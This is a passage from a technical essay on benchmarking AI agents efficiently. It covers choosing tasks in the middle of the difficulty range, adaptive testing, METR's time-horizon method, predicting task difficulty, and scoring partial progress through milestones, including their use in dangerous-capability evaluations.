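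The middle band's advantage over random selection is smaller than it looks in the table. One of the eight benchmarks, SciCode, had so few tasks in the band that every rule did badly, and random selection had the lowest score reported. Without SciCode, the averages are 0.94 for the middle band and 0.88 for random selection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had the most agents, the two tied at 0.98. Consistency is the stronger argument for the middle-band rule. Outside SciCode, its worst result was 0.87, while an unlucky random draw could score as low as 0.54.

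The correlations are high partly because the chosen tasks are themselves part of the full benchmark. Keeping only tasks with pass rates of 10–90% gave a correlation of 0.98 but removed only about 30% of tasks.

### Why rankings survive a new scaffold and scores don't

Ndzomga also tried to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark, and measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in agents' scores that the predictions explain. With the best rule for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 when one agent was hidden to 0.65 when a whole scaffold was hidden. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

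Suppose three agents score 60%, 50% and 40%, and a better scaffold adds 15 points to each. Predictions based on the old scaffold are now 15 points too low, but the order doesn't change. According to Ndzomga, changing the scaffold mostly shifts or stretches all the scores together. The ranking stays the same as long as the agents' individual deviations from this shared change are smaller than the gaps between their scores.

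This explanation could fail if developers tune a scaffold to one model, because the scaffold would then help that model more than others. Ndzomga suggests that tuning rarely lifts a weak model above a much stronger one, and that tuned scaffolds may be a minority, but the data don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, two closely matched agents could still be ranked in the wrong order, because close pairs are the easiest to reverse. Even with the best rule for each benchmark, about one pair in ten came out in the wrong order when a scaffold was hidden.

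An agent's pass rate on the middle band is a poor estimate of its full score. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) adapted the rule by picking the 20% of each benchmark's tasks with pass rates closest to 50%, and used an agent's pass rate on them as the estimate. The median error on SWE-bench Verified was 12.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, it was 31.1 points, compared with 9.3. The method beat random selection on only two of ten benchmarks. Such errors are expected because tasks that half the agents pass are harder than average on an easy benchmark and easier than average on a hard one. Ndzomga recommends either reporting only rankings or converting the result to a predicted full score and stating its uncertainty.

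### Where the rule breaks down

Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, were in the band. If fewer than 10% of a benchmark's tasks qualify, Ndzomga advises widening the band to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. He doesn't recommend the method for benchmarks as lopsided as SciCode.

The rule also requires five to ten agents to have already run every task, or closer to fifteen for stable results. If five agents each have a 50% chance of passing a task, its observed pass rate will fall outside the 30–70% band 38% of the time by luck. With ten agents, this will happen 11% of the time.

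Selections also go out of date as agents improve. Over three and a half months, Terminal-Bench's list grew from 50 agents to 101. The middle band still ranked the new agents well, but Ndzomga found that the selection got worse over time and warns that a large jump in capability could quickly invalidate it. Ndzomga suggests running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, since random selection averaged 0.82.

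### Adaptive testing

The 30–70% rule gives every agent the same tasks. Adaptive testing, which examiners developed for people, chooses tasks for each agent during the test. It needs a fitted difficulty for every task and then repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the agent's ability. Before the first run, this is a guess.
2. Pick the unused task that would be most informative at that ability.
3. Run the task and update the estimate.
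4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

With the Rasch model, step 2 picks the task whose difficulty is closest to the estimate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same loop to safety tests but uses the two-parameter model, which also accounts for discrimination.

Here is a short example with the Rasch model. The evaluator first guesses an ability of 0, with a standard error of 2.

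| Run | Task difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | pass | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | pass | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | fail | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | fail | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Four runs give a rough estimate of the agent's ability. Even with tasks perfectly matched to that ability, the evaluator needs about 12 more runs to reach a standard error of 0.5, or about 40 more to reach 0.3. These numbers assume local independence. When that assumption fails, an adaptive test will stop too early unless the evaluator corrects for it. *Enough is enough*, a forum post about diminishing returns from extra questions, proposes doing so by scaling down the total information.

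Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested the method on six language models at 61 to 94 points during training, which is useful for studying progress because models generally improve as training continues. They estimated question difficulties from the results of 102 other models. With ten adaptively chosen questions per benchmark, they predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill with an average error of 10 places, compared with 20 for random questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places. Adaptive selection also cut the fluctuation between training checkpoints by more than half. Late in one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random questions had stopped rising, but the ability estimate from adaptive testing continued to rise.

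The number of questions needed for a fixed precision varied from about 20 early in training to over 80 midway. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar stopping rule on finished models. On a common-sense test of 5,600 questions, 41 adaptively chosen questions estimated ability more accurately than 100 random ones. The method picks at random from the five most informative questions so the test doesn't draw too heavily on one type.

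### When each run takes hours

Those two studies used short questions that a model can answer in seconds, whereas agent runs are slower and cost more. According to *Agent psychometrics*, evaluating one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, so the possible savings are large. The paper simulated adaptive testing for 30 combinations of model and scaffold, basing its first guess on how the same model had done with other scaffolds and the same scaffold with other models. Before any runs, that guess was as accurate as random testing was after about ten tasks. By about 40 tasks, adaptive and random testing were equally accurate. Much of the early gain therefore came from a good first guess.

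Choosing each task based on the last result also means running tasks one after another. If each of 25 tasks takes three hours, an adaptive test takes 75 hours, while a fixed set run in parallel takes three. Choosing tasks in batches is a compromise. Five batches of five would take 15 hours and still let the evaluator adjust the difficulty four times.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, faced this choice with a data analysis agent that has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They used 287 earlier runs to estimate the questions' difficulty and 287 later runs to test how well different subsets of questions predicted the full score.

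| Questions run | Random | Fixed set, spread over difficulty | Adaptive (Rasch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

*Average error in percentage points.*

Adaptive testing with the Rasch model was worse than random selection for small tests. A version that modeled several abilities beat random selection at every size, with an error of 1.0 point at 200 questions. She and Lin still deployed the fixed sets because these can run in parallel and show which questions had different results between agent versions. An adaptive test tends to give an improved agent harder questions than its predecessor, so comparing their scores depends on accurate difficulty estimates. They didn't measure how often a reduced set would miss a real improvement or decline, which matters more for detecting progress than the average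 error does.

### The next agent's gains

The hardest tasks are nearly useless for ranking today's agents, since the few passes on them may be luck. But Ndzomga's results don't show that these tasks are useless for detecting progress, because the test measured only how well tasks reproduce the current ranking. A task that all agents fail adds zero to every score, so removing it can't change the ranking, however much it might reveal about the next agent.

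When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models scored 0.5% or less, so a rule that kept only tasks agents pass 30–70% of the time would have left few games or none. Nearly all of the later progress was on games that this rule would have discarded.

The rule also relies on a pass rate averaged over many agents, which can be far from the pass rate of the agent the evaluator is interested in. Suppose five agents have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the Rasch scale, and the developer of the strongest one wants to detect a one-unit gain.

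| Task difficulty | Pass rate of the five agents | In the 30–70% band? | Strongest agent, before → after | Runs per version to detect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | yes | 88% → 95% | 229 |
| 1.2 | 30% | just | 69% → 86% | 93 |
| 2.5 | 14% | no | 38% → 62% | 61 |
| 4 | 4% | no | 12% → 27% | 106 |

The rule excludes the best task for this developer. Even the task with a group pass rate of 4% needs fewer than half as many runs as the one in the center of the band. A 10–90% band would help a lot because it would keep tasks up to a difficulty of about 2.9, where the strongest agent passes 29% of the time.

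Adaptive testing adjusts to each agent, but Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than all earlier ones quickly reaches questions that none of them answered correctly, which the test can't rank by difficulty. Li and colleagues found that errors in estimated ability grew by half, from 0.084 to 0.126, when they fitted difficulties to older models and tested newer ones.

Methods that predict a full score from a few questions also become less reliable with stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. All 11 methods depended on the new model resembling the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that prediction fails at the frontier, where evaluators need it most. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a few results from the new model itself improved predictions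 more than data from additional older models did.

### A middle band and a reserve

An evaluator who needs both rankings and early signs of progress can divide the task set in two and spend most of the runs on a dense middle band. For ranking a group of agents, this band consists of tasks that 30–70% of them pass. For tracking one agent, it should be centered on that agent's own pass rates, or slightly above its ability if the evaluator expects a large gain.

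The rest of the set is a reserve of harder tasks of varying difficulty that agents now almost always fail. Each task has to be solvable, because agents would fail an unsolvable one however capable they were.

A reserve can need few runs. Suppose it has 20 tasks that are four units above an agent's ability, so the agent passes each about 2% of the time, and each task is run once per release. If the next version is no better, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing three or more. If it gains three units, its pass rate on these tasks rises to 27%, and its chance of passing three or more rises to about 94%. After a gain of one unit, that chance is only 7%. The reserve can therefore detect large gains, but the middle band is needed to detect small ones. These figures assume that the 20 results are independent, so the tasks shouldn't all depend on the same missing skill.

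The evaluator should report the two parts separately. Including the reserve in the average would add noise to the ranking of current agents, and three new passes on hard tasks would hardly change the total. Once agents regularly pass a reserve task, the evaluator can move it into the middle band when renewing the set.

Without a reserve, a large jump would still show in the middle band, because the new agent would pass nearly every task there. But the evaluator couldn't tell whether the agent was slightly or far beyond that band's difficulty.

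Agents have failed almost every attempt at the reserve tasks, so the evaluator can't use past results to space those tasks out by difficulty and needs to estimate their difficulty in some other way.

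## Estimating difficulty before agents have tried the task

Evaluators can rank tasks that no agent has passed by how long people take to do them, since people can already do many of these tasks. They can also predict a task's difficulty from its instructions, files and reference solution. Both estimates are rough, and the larger their errors, the more candidate tasks an evaluator has to build to get a few of the right difficulty.

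### Timing people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that an agent passes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization calculates it:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
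2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 1 and 8 hours, this is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 3.3 hours, so one slow person counts for less.
3. METR runs the agent six times on each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of passing from the human time.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

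The curve in step 4 has this formula, where the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of passing:

log odds of passing = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α reflects the agent's ability and β is the drop in log odds when human time doubles. The two terms cancel at the time horizon, where log₂(human time) = α/β. With β = 0.6 and a time horizon of 2 hours, the agent would pass about 65% of runs on one-hour tasks, 35% on four-hour tasks and 14% on 16-hour tasks.

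This is the Rasch model with human time in place of a fitted difficulty. An evaluator can therefore place a task on the scale once someone has timed a person doing it, even if every agent has failed it.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

The curve also describes the average task of a given length, and individual tasks can be far from that average. For example, METR then estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So even among tasks close to its horizon in length, only about one in three was clearly at its capability boundary. The true share may be somewhat higher, because an agent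 with a 10% chance of passing a task will fail all six runs 53% of the time.

Human time also predicts difficulty better for some kinds of work than for others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that it strongly predicts success on METR's software tasks. But they cite a METR study that found a low correlation on video understanding, and another study that found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. An evaluator moving into a new field should check the relationship on tasks within agents' reach before relying on it for harder ones.

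### Errors in the human times

About four people typically attempt each of METR's tasks, and step 2 excludes those who fail. If three give up and the fourth succeeds in two hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have no valid human timing, often because too few people succeeded, and METR uses an expert's estimate instead. The missing timings are probably mostly for the hardest tasks, where an evaluator most needs them.

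*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, includes these uncertainties in the final estimates. This widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation.

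The doubling time holds up well against a constant proportional error in the human times. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. This can't be checked with the public data.

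A constant error also does little harm when an evaluator places new tasks relative to an agent's horizon, provided that the same sort of people timed the old and new tasks. METR's contractors come to each task with little context, like a new hire, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need for similar work in their usual job. Suppose an evaluator asks a project's own developers to time a new task, and they take two hours where a contractor would take six. The evaluator will group it with METR's two-hour tasks, and agents will do much worse on it than expected.

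### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

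Agents soon outgrew the new suite too. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. METR also estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the interval covers about 16 months of progress at that rate.

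Cotra (2026) explains why the interval is so wide in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours (METR's count of 31 is for the whole suite). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. The fit needs tasks both shorter and longer than the point where an agent passes half the time. With so few longer tasks, a nearly flat curve and a steep one fit the results about equally well, but they cross 50% at very different human times.

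The estimate then depends more on the statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In METR's November report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

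An agent's horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, so adding tasks can change it even when the agent stays the same. When METR moved to the larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. New tasks were the main reason, along with chance and a small effect from new testing software. Almost all the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but together they steepened the trend. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

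Very long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could share them out. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. For example, a month-long software project breaks into tickets that several people can work on at once, but nobody can usefully split the debugging of one failing test. An agent that can do 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects by handing out the pieces. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A METR colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time.

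A single debugging problem that takes an expert 40 hours is very different from a bundle of forty one-hour chores for someone building a reserve of hard tasks, even if both are labeled "40 hours".

### Equal multiples of time are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve from human time to difficulty, shared by all the models. In their fuller version, each task can also be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and related tasks can deviate together.

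The fitted curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that took people ten times as long was hardly any harder for the models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families, hid a fifth of the families at a time, and predicted the hidden results. The curve beat a straight line on all twelve of their accuracy measures. Most of the advantage came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the two gave nearly the same results.

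The criticism casts more doubt on the minutes marked on METR's vertical axis than on its exponential trend, which still seems to be a good record of ability. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. An ability estimate draws on tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has little effect on it.

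Tasks that take people 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 minutes have about the same average difficulty, so a builder who makes one of each will not get an even spread. Today's agents are well past that range, but nobody knows the shape of the curve relating difficulty to task length beyond METR's longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight. If it flattens again, 160-hour tasks held in reserve would be no harder than 40-hour ones, and agents would start passing all the reserve tasks at about the same time.

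### Inferring human time from agents' results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, February 2026) does the reverse, estimating human time from difficulty. According to *Agent psychometrics*, *BRIDGE* found that difficulty fitted from models' results rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. A line fitted to tasks that people have timed can then be used to estimate human time for untimed tasks. If each doubling of human time adds 0.6 units of difficulty, a task 1.2 units harder than the typical one-hour task would be a four-hour task.

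This saves paying experts, but it needs results from agents first, so it can't infer a time for a task that they have all failed. It also works badly where the curve is flat. Tasks of 2 and 30 minutes have almost the same difficulty on Nguyen and Fithian's curve, so an inferred time in that range could be wrong by a factor of up to 15. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* tried a similar calibration on the tasks in its large collection that had human times, and the rank correlation on held-out tasks was only 0.42.

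### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Two papers from 2026 predict difficulty without timing people or running agents on the new task. Both start from tasks that agents have already attempted, estimate each task's difficulty with a Rasch model, and look for features associated with high difficulty.

*Agent psychometrics* predicts the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the state of the code repository, the reference solution and the tests that decide whether a run passes. It turns these into numbers in two ways. In the first, a language model grades each task on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy it is to verify a solution. In the second, an open-weight model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A linear formula then predicts difficulty from the numbers, and the Rasch model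 combines this difficulty with an agent's known ability to estimate the agent's chance of passing.

The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The baseline in the table predicts each agent's average pass rate, whatever the task.

| Benchmark | Baseline | Both kinds of feature | Difficulty fitted from actual results |
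|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

*AUC on tasks left out of the training data.*

SWE-bench Pro is harder and more varied than SWE-bench Verified. In GSO, the agent has to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed an expert achieved.

The most useful inputs varied by benchmark. When a language model graded SWE-bench Verified tasks, the AUC was 0.79 with the problem statement alone and 0.85 with all the inputs. On Terminal-Bench, the extra inputs added only 0.01. On GSO, removing the reference solution hurt the predictions most, perhaps because it is hard to judge how much work a request to "make this faster" involves without seeing how an expert did it. A builder who follows good practice and writes a reference solution and tests for each new task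 already has everything the method needs.

*Agent psychometrics* also splits an agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold, and adds the two. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, so this puts several benchmarks on one scale. The method also predicts results for new pairings of model and scaffold, with an AUC of 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.85 for a baseline that used each task's average pass rate. But it needs earlier results for both the model and the scaffold, and the paper warns that simple addition may stop working as developers train models for their own scaffolds.

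### A stricter test of prediction

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* objects to AUC as a measure. Strong agents pass more often than weak ones, so a formula that accounts for agent strength will score well even if it uses no information about the tasks. On the paper's data, giving every task the same difficulty produced an AUC of 0.72. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.81, even though this doesn't separate easy tasks from hard ones within a benchmark.

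The criticism doesn't invalidate the earlier results, because *Agent psychometrics* compared its predictions with this kind of baseline. The features should be judged by how much of the gap between the baseline and fitted difficulties they close. Based on the table, they closed a little over half of it on SWE-bench Verified and about 30% on Terminal-Bench.

The second paper used a much broader collection of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including web navigation, mathematics, cybersecurity and office work. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote out its reasoning about how to proceed. The researchers then ran a smaller open-weight model on this text and recorded its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction of each next word is. They expected reasoning about harder tasks to be harder to predict. The full version used five such models, along with embeddings and facts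 about the task's structure. The paper estimates that this takes a twenty-fifth as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as running agents ten times on each task.

| Inputs | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Embedding | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Entropy, one reader | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Everything | 0.40 | 0.23 |

*Rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within benchmarks.*

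In a related test with all the inputs, the formula put 68% of task pairs in the right order on familiar benchmarks and 60% on an unseen one, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy varied so much between unseen benchmarks that the predictions were probably useless for some of them.

The formula predicted the same difficulty for two SWE-bench Verified tasks, slightly above the benchmark's average, but agents passed one 72% of the time and the other 9%. OpenAI had audited both tasks and found that the harder one left out information the agent needed, while the easier one showed signs of contamination. Large gaps between prediction and result can therefore help evaluators find tasks worth inspecting, but the researchers picked these two examples because of the audit, so they can't be used to estimate how often this works.

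A weak predictor also makes it hard to find tasks beyond the capability boundary, because its predictions stay close to the average. With a correlation of about 0.4, predicted difficulties vary only about 0.4 times as much as real ones. If 16% of tasks in a pool are at least one standard deviation harder than average, the formula would predict that level of difficulty for fewer than 1% of all tasks in the pool, so it would miss most of the hard ones.

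Neither paper tested whether a formula trained only on easier tasks could recognize the hardest ones. *Agent psychometrics* came closest by training on three benchmarks and predicting results on GSO, which it describes as very challenging. Its best version had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the baseline and 0.91 for fitted difficulties. The paper calls predictions for a new benchmark a coarse first estimate, to be refined once some agents have run.

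### How often a new task lands in the useful range

Suppose an evaluator wants tasks half a unit above an agent's ability, the best place to detect a gain of one unit, and builds some whose predicted difficulty is exactly that. The agent's pass rate is between 10% and 90% when the true difficulty is within 2.2 units of its ability. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is

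Φ((2.2 − *m*)/*s*) − Φ((−2.2 − *m*)/*s*)

where *m* is the predicted difficulty minus the agent's ability (here 0.5), *s* is the standard error of the prediction, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For pass rates between 30% and 70%, 0.85 replaces 2.2.

| Standard error of predicted difficulty | Chance of a 10–90% pass rate | Chance of a 30–70% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
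| 0.5 | over 99% | 75% |
| 1 | 95% | 55% |
| 2.3 | 65% | 28% |
| 5 | 34% | 13% |

The third row is a rough guess at the error when predicting difficulty from features on a familiar benchmark. The published difficulties of the two audited tasks imply that difficulty on SWE-bench Verified has a standard deviation of about 2.5 units. Predictions with a correlation of 0.4 reduce that spread by only about 8%, which leaves an error of about 2.3 units.

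The last row, for human time, is a guess. If runs were independent, an error of about 5 units would produce GPT-5's pattern on tasks near its horizon, where it always passes a third, always fails a third and has mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs agree more often than independent runs would, so the real error is probably smaller. METR's tasks range from seconds to more than a day of human work, so they differ far more in difficulty than the tasks of one benchmark, and features might do even worse on them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that features predict difficulty better than human time does.

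To end up with 20 tasks that the agent passes 30–70% of the time, the evaluator would need about 70 candidates if the difficulty estimates have an error of 2.3, or about 150 if the error is 5. A few trial runs usually take less work than building that many tasks. If the error is 2.3 and the evaluator runs the agent four times on each candidate, keeping only those with both passes and failures, about half the candidates will remain. About 89% of those will have true pass rates of 10–90%, compared with 65% of all the candidates.

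Errors of this size do more harm in the reserve of hard tasks. When all 20 reserve tasks were exactly four units above the agent's ability, the chance of a false alarm, meaning that an unimproved agent passes three or more, was 0.5%. If the difficulties are predictions with an error of 2.3, some tasks will be much easier than intended, and that chance rises to about 23%.

Trial runs fix most of this problem. If the evaluator runs the current agent four times on each candidate task and discards any that the agent passes even once, starting with about 25 candidates will leave 20 tasks. The chance of a false alarm then falls to about 3%, while a gain of three units still has about a 93% chance of producing three or more passes.

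The trial can't identify tasks that are too hard. About a quarter of the remaining tasks will be more than six units above the agent's ability, so it would pass them less than 5% of the time even after a three-unit gain. If the evaluator records only whether each run passed, four failures on one of these tasks look the same as four failures on a well-placed one.

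## Near-successes: what failed runs reveal

A pass rate of zero can hide large differences between agents. Suppose a task is to find a file, convert its contents and email the result. One agent never finds the file, while another converts the contents correctly but emails the result to the wrong address. Both fail, but the second probably needs a much smaller improvement to pass.

An agent nearly succeeds at a task when it completes many of the steps but fails, produces a final result that is almost correct, passes only occasionally across many runs, or passes only with a measured amount of help. An agent can show any one of these kinds of near-success without the others, and they support different conclusions.

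### Counting completed steps

Counting milestones, the checkable intermediate steps of a task, can distinguish agents that have the same pass rate. On 140 desktop tasks in *MacAgentBench* (2026), two models each passed 1.4%, or about two tasks, but the larger one earned 12.9% of the available partial credit and the smaller one 8.9%.

Agents may earn some of that credit without doing any work. A few of the benchmark's checks verify that the agent left existing files alone, so an agent that did nothing would pass them. Evaluators can measure how much credit this accounts for by grading a run in which the agent takes no action.

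The same run can also earn very different partial scores. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for web agents, groups a task's checks into checkpoints and scores them in several ways. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and a run passes both checks in the first and four of the eight in the second. Its strict score is 0 because it failed the task. Its score is 50% if only completed checkpoints count, and 75% if the score is the average share of checks passed in each checkpoint (100% and 50%).

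*WebArena-Pro* (2026) counts a check as failed if it depends on an earlier check that failed. A run that fails only the second of five checks in a chain scores 20% instead of 80%. This rule withholds credit for later steps that only look right, but it also hides which later steps the agent can do.

The software that detects milestones can also be wrong. For *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark set in Minecraft, people watched Claude Opus 4.6's runs and rated them out of five. Runs in which the software detected every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs in which it detected none averaged below 3. This is only modest support for the software's accuracy, because it compares the two extremes for a single model.

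### Estimating a pass rate from milestones

Milestones can also help estimate a pass rate that is too low to measure directly. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them this way in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). If no run of the whole task passed, they divided the task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplied the pass rates. An agent that passes each of five independent milestones 60% of the time would pass the whole task about 8% of the time. At 70% per milestone, the figure rises to about 17%.

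Testing each milestone separately reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a task's overall pass rate precisely. Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a pass rate of 5%, so the overall rate is 0.25%. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second, and the chance that no run passes both is 78%. Trying each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same computation as the full runs, but reduces the standard error of the estimated overall rate from 0.5 percentage points to 0.16.

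Even a record with no passes can put an upper limit on an agent's chance of success. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance of passing the whole task in one try below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed this record in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. They counted each try at one milestone as an attempt and required 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, because it then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. An agent that saves its work to disk is closer to the second case.

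### Why the product is often too low

Multiplying milestone pass rates to estimate overall success is valid only if passing one milestone doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Suppose an agent picks a good plan in half its runs and then passes each of five milestones 90% of the time. In the other half, it picks a bad plan and passes each 30% of the time. An evaluator who tests the milestones separately will find a pass rate of 60% on each and estimate 8% overall. The true rate is about 30%, because runs that pass the first milestone are mostly those with the good plan. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the extreme case, in which one hidden cause decides every step. Two milestones with a pass rate of *r* then give an overall rate of *r*, not *r*².

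Højmark and colleagues (2024) later tested the milestone method on ten small tasks, with 100 runs per measurement. The estimates mostly matched the true pass rates when they counted only runs that passed every milestone in the planned order. When they graded only the final answer, the estimates were usually too low, and on seven of the ten tasks the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. Agents can skip a milestone, do the steps in another order or find an unplanned route, so failing a milestone doesn't always mean failing the task.

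The estimate can also be too high. On one task, the agent did poor work on the first milestone, but the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution. They estimated an overall success rate of 4.3%, when the true rate was 1%. Underestimates are a more serious problem for an evaluator who wants to show that an agent can't do something dangerous.

### Rare passes

Running the whole task many times avoids these assumptions. An agent with a 2% pass rate has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 50 runs, but an 18% chance in ten. If an agent fails all ten runs, its true pass rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 2%, an evaluator needs 149 failures in a row.

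*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) proposes fixing the number of passes instead of the number of runs. The evaluator repeats the task until the model has passed, say, ten times, then estimates the pass rate as ten divided by the number of runs. The standard error is about 30% of the estimate, whether the true rate is 10% or 0.01%.

This is practical for short questions and small models, but running agents costs far more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one full-length run of Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated network cost about $85. At a 1% pass rate, ten passes would take about 1,000 runs and cost about $85,000.

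A genuine pass shows that the agent has all the skills the task requires under those conditions and lacks only reliability. It doesn't show what goes wrong in the other runs. Someone should also read the passing run, since a lucky guess or a faulty grader can produce a rare pass.

### Passing with measured help

If an agent never passed a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turned to a third method, expert best-of-N:

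1. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions.
2. Software ranks them by the probability the model gave them.
3. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that makes progress.
4. Picking the action in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help.

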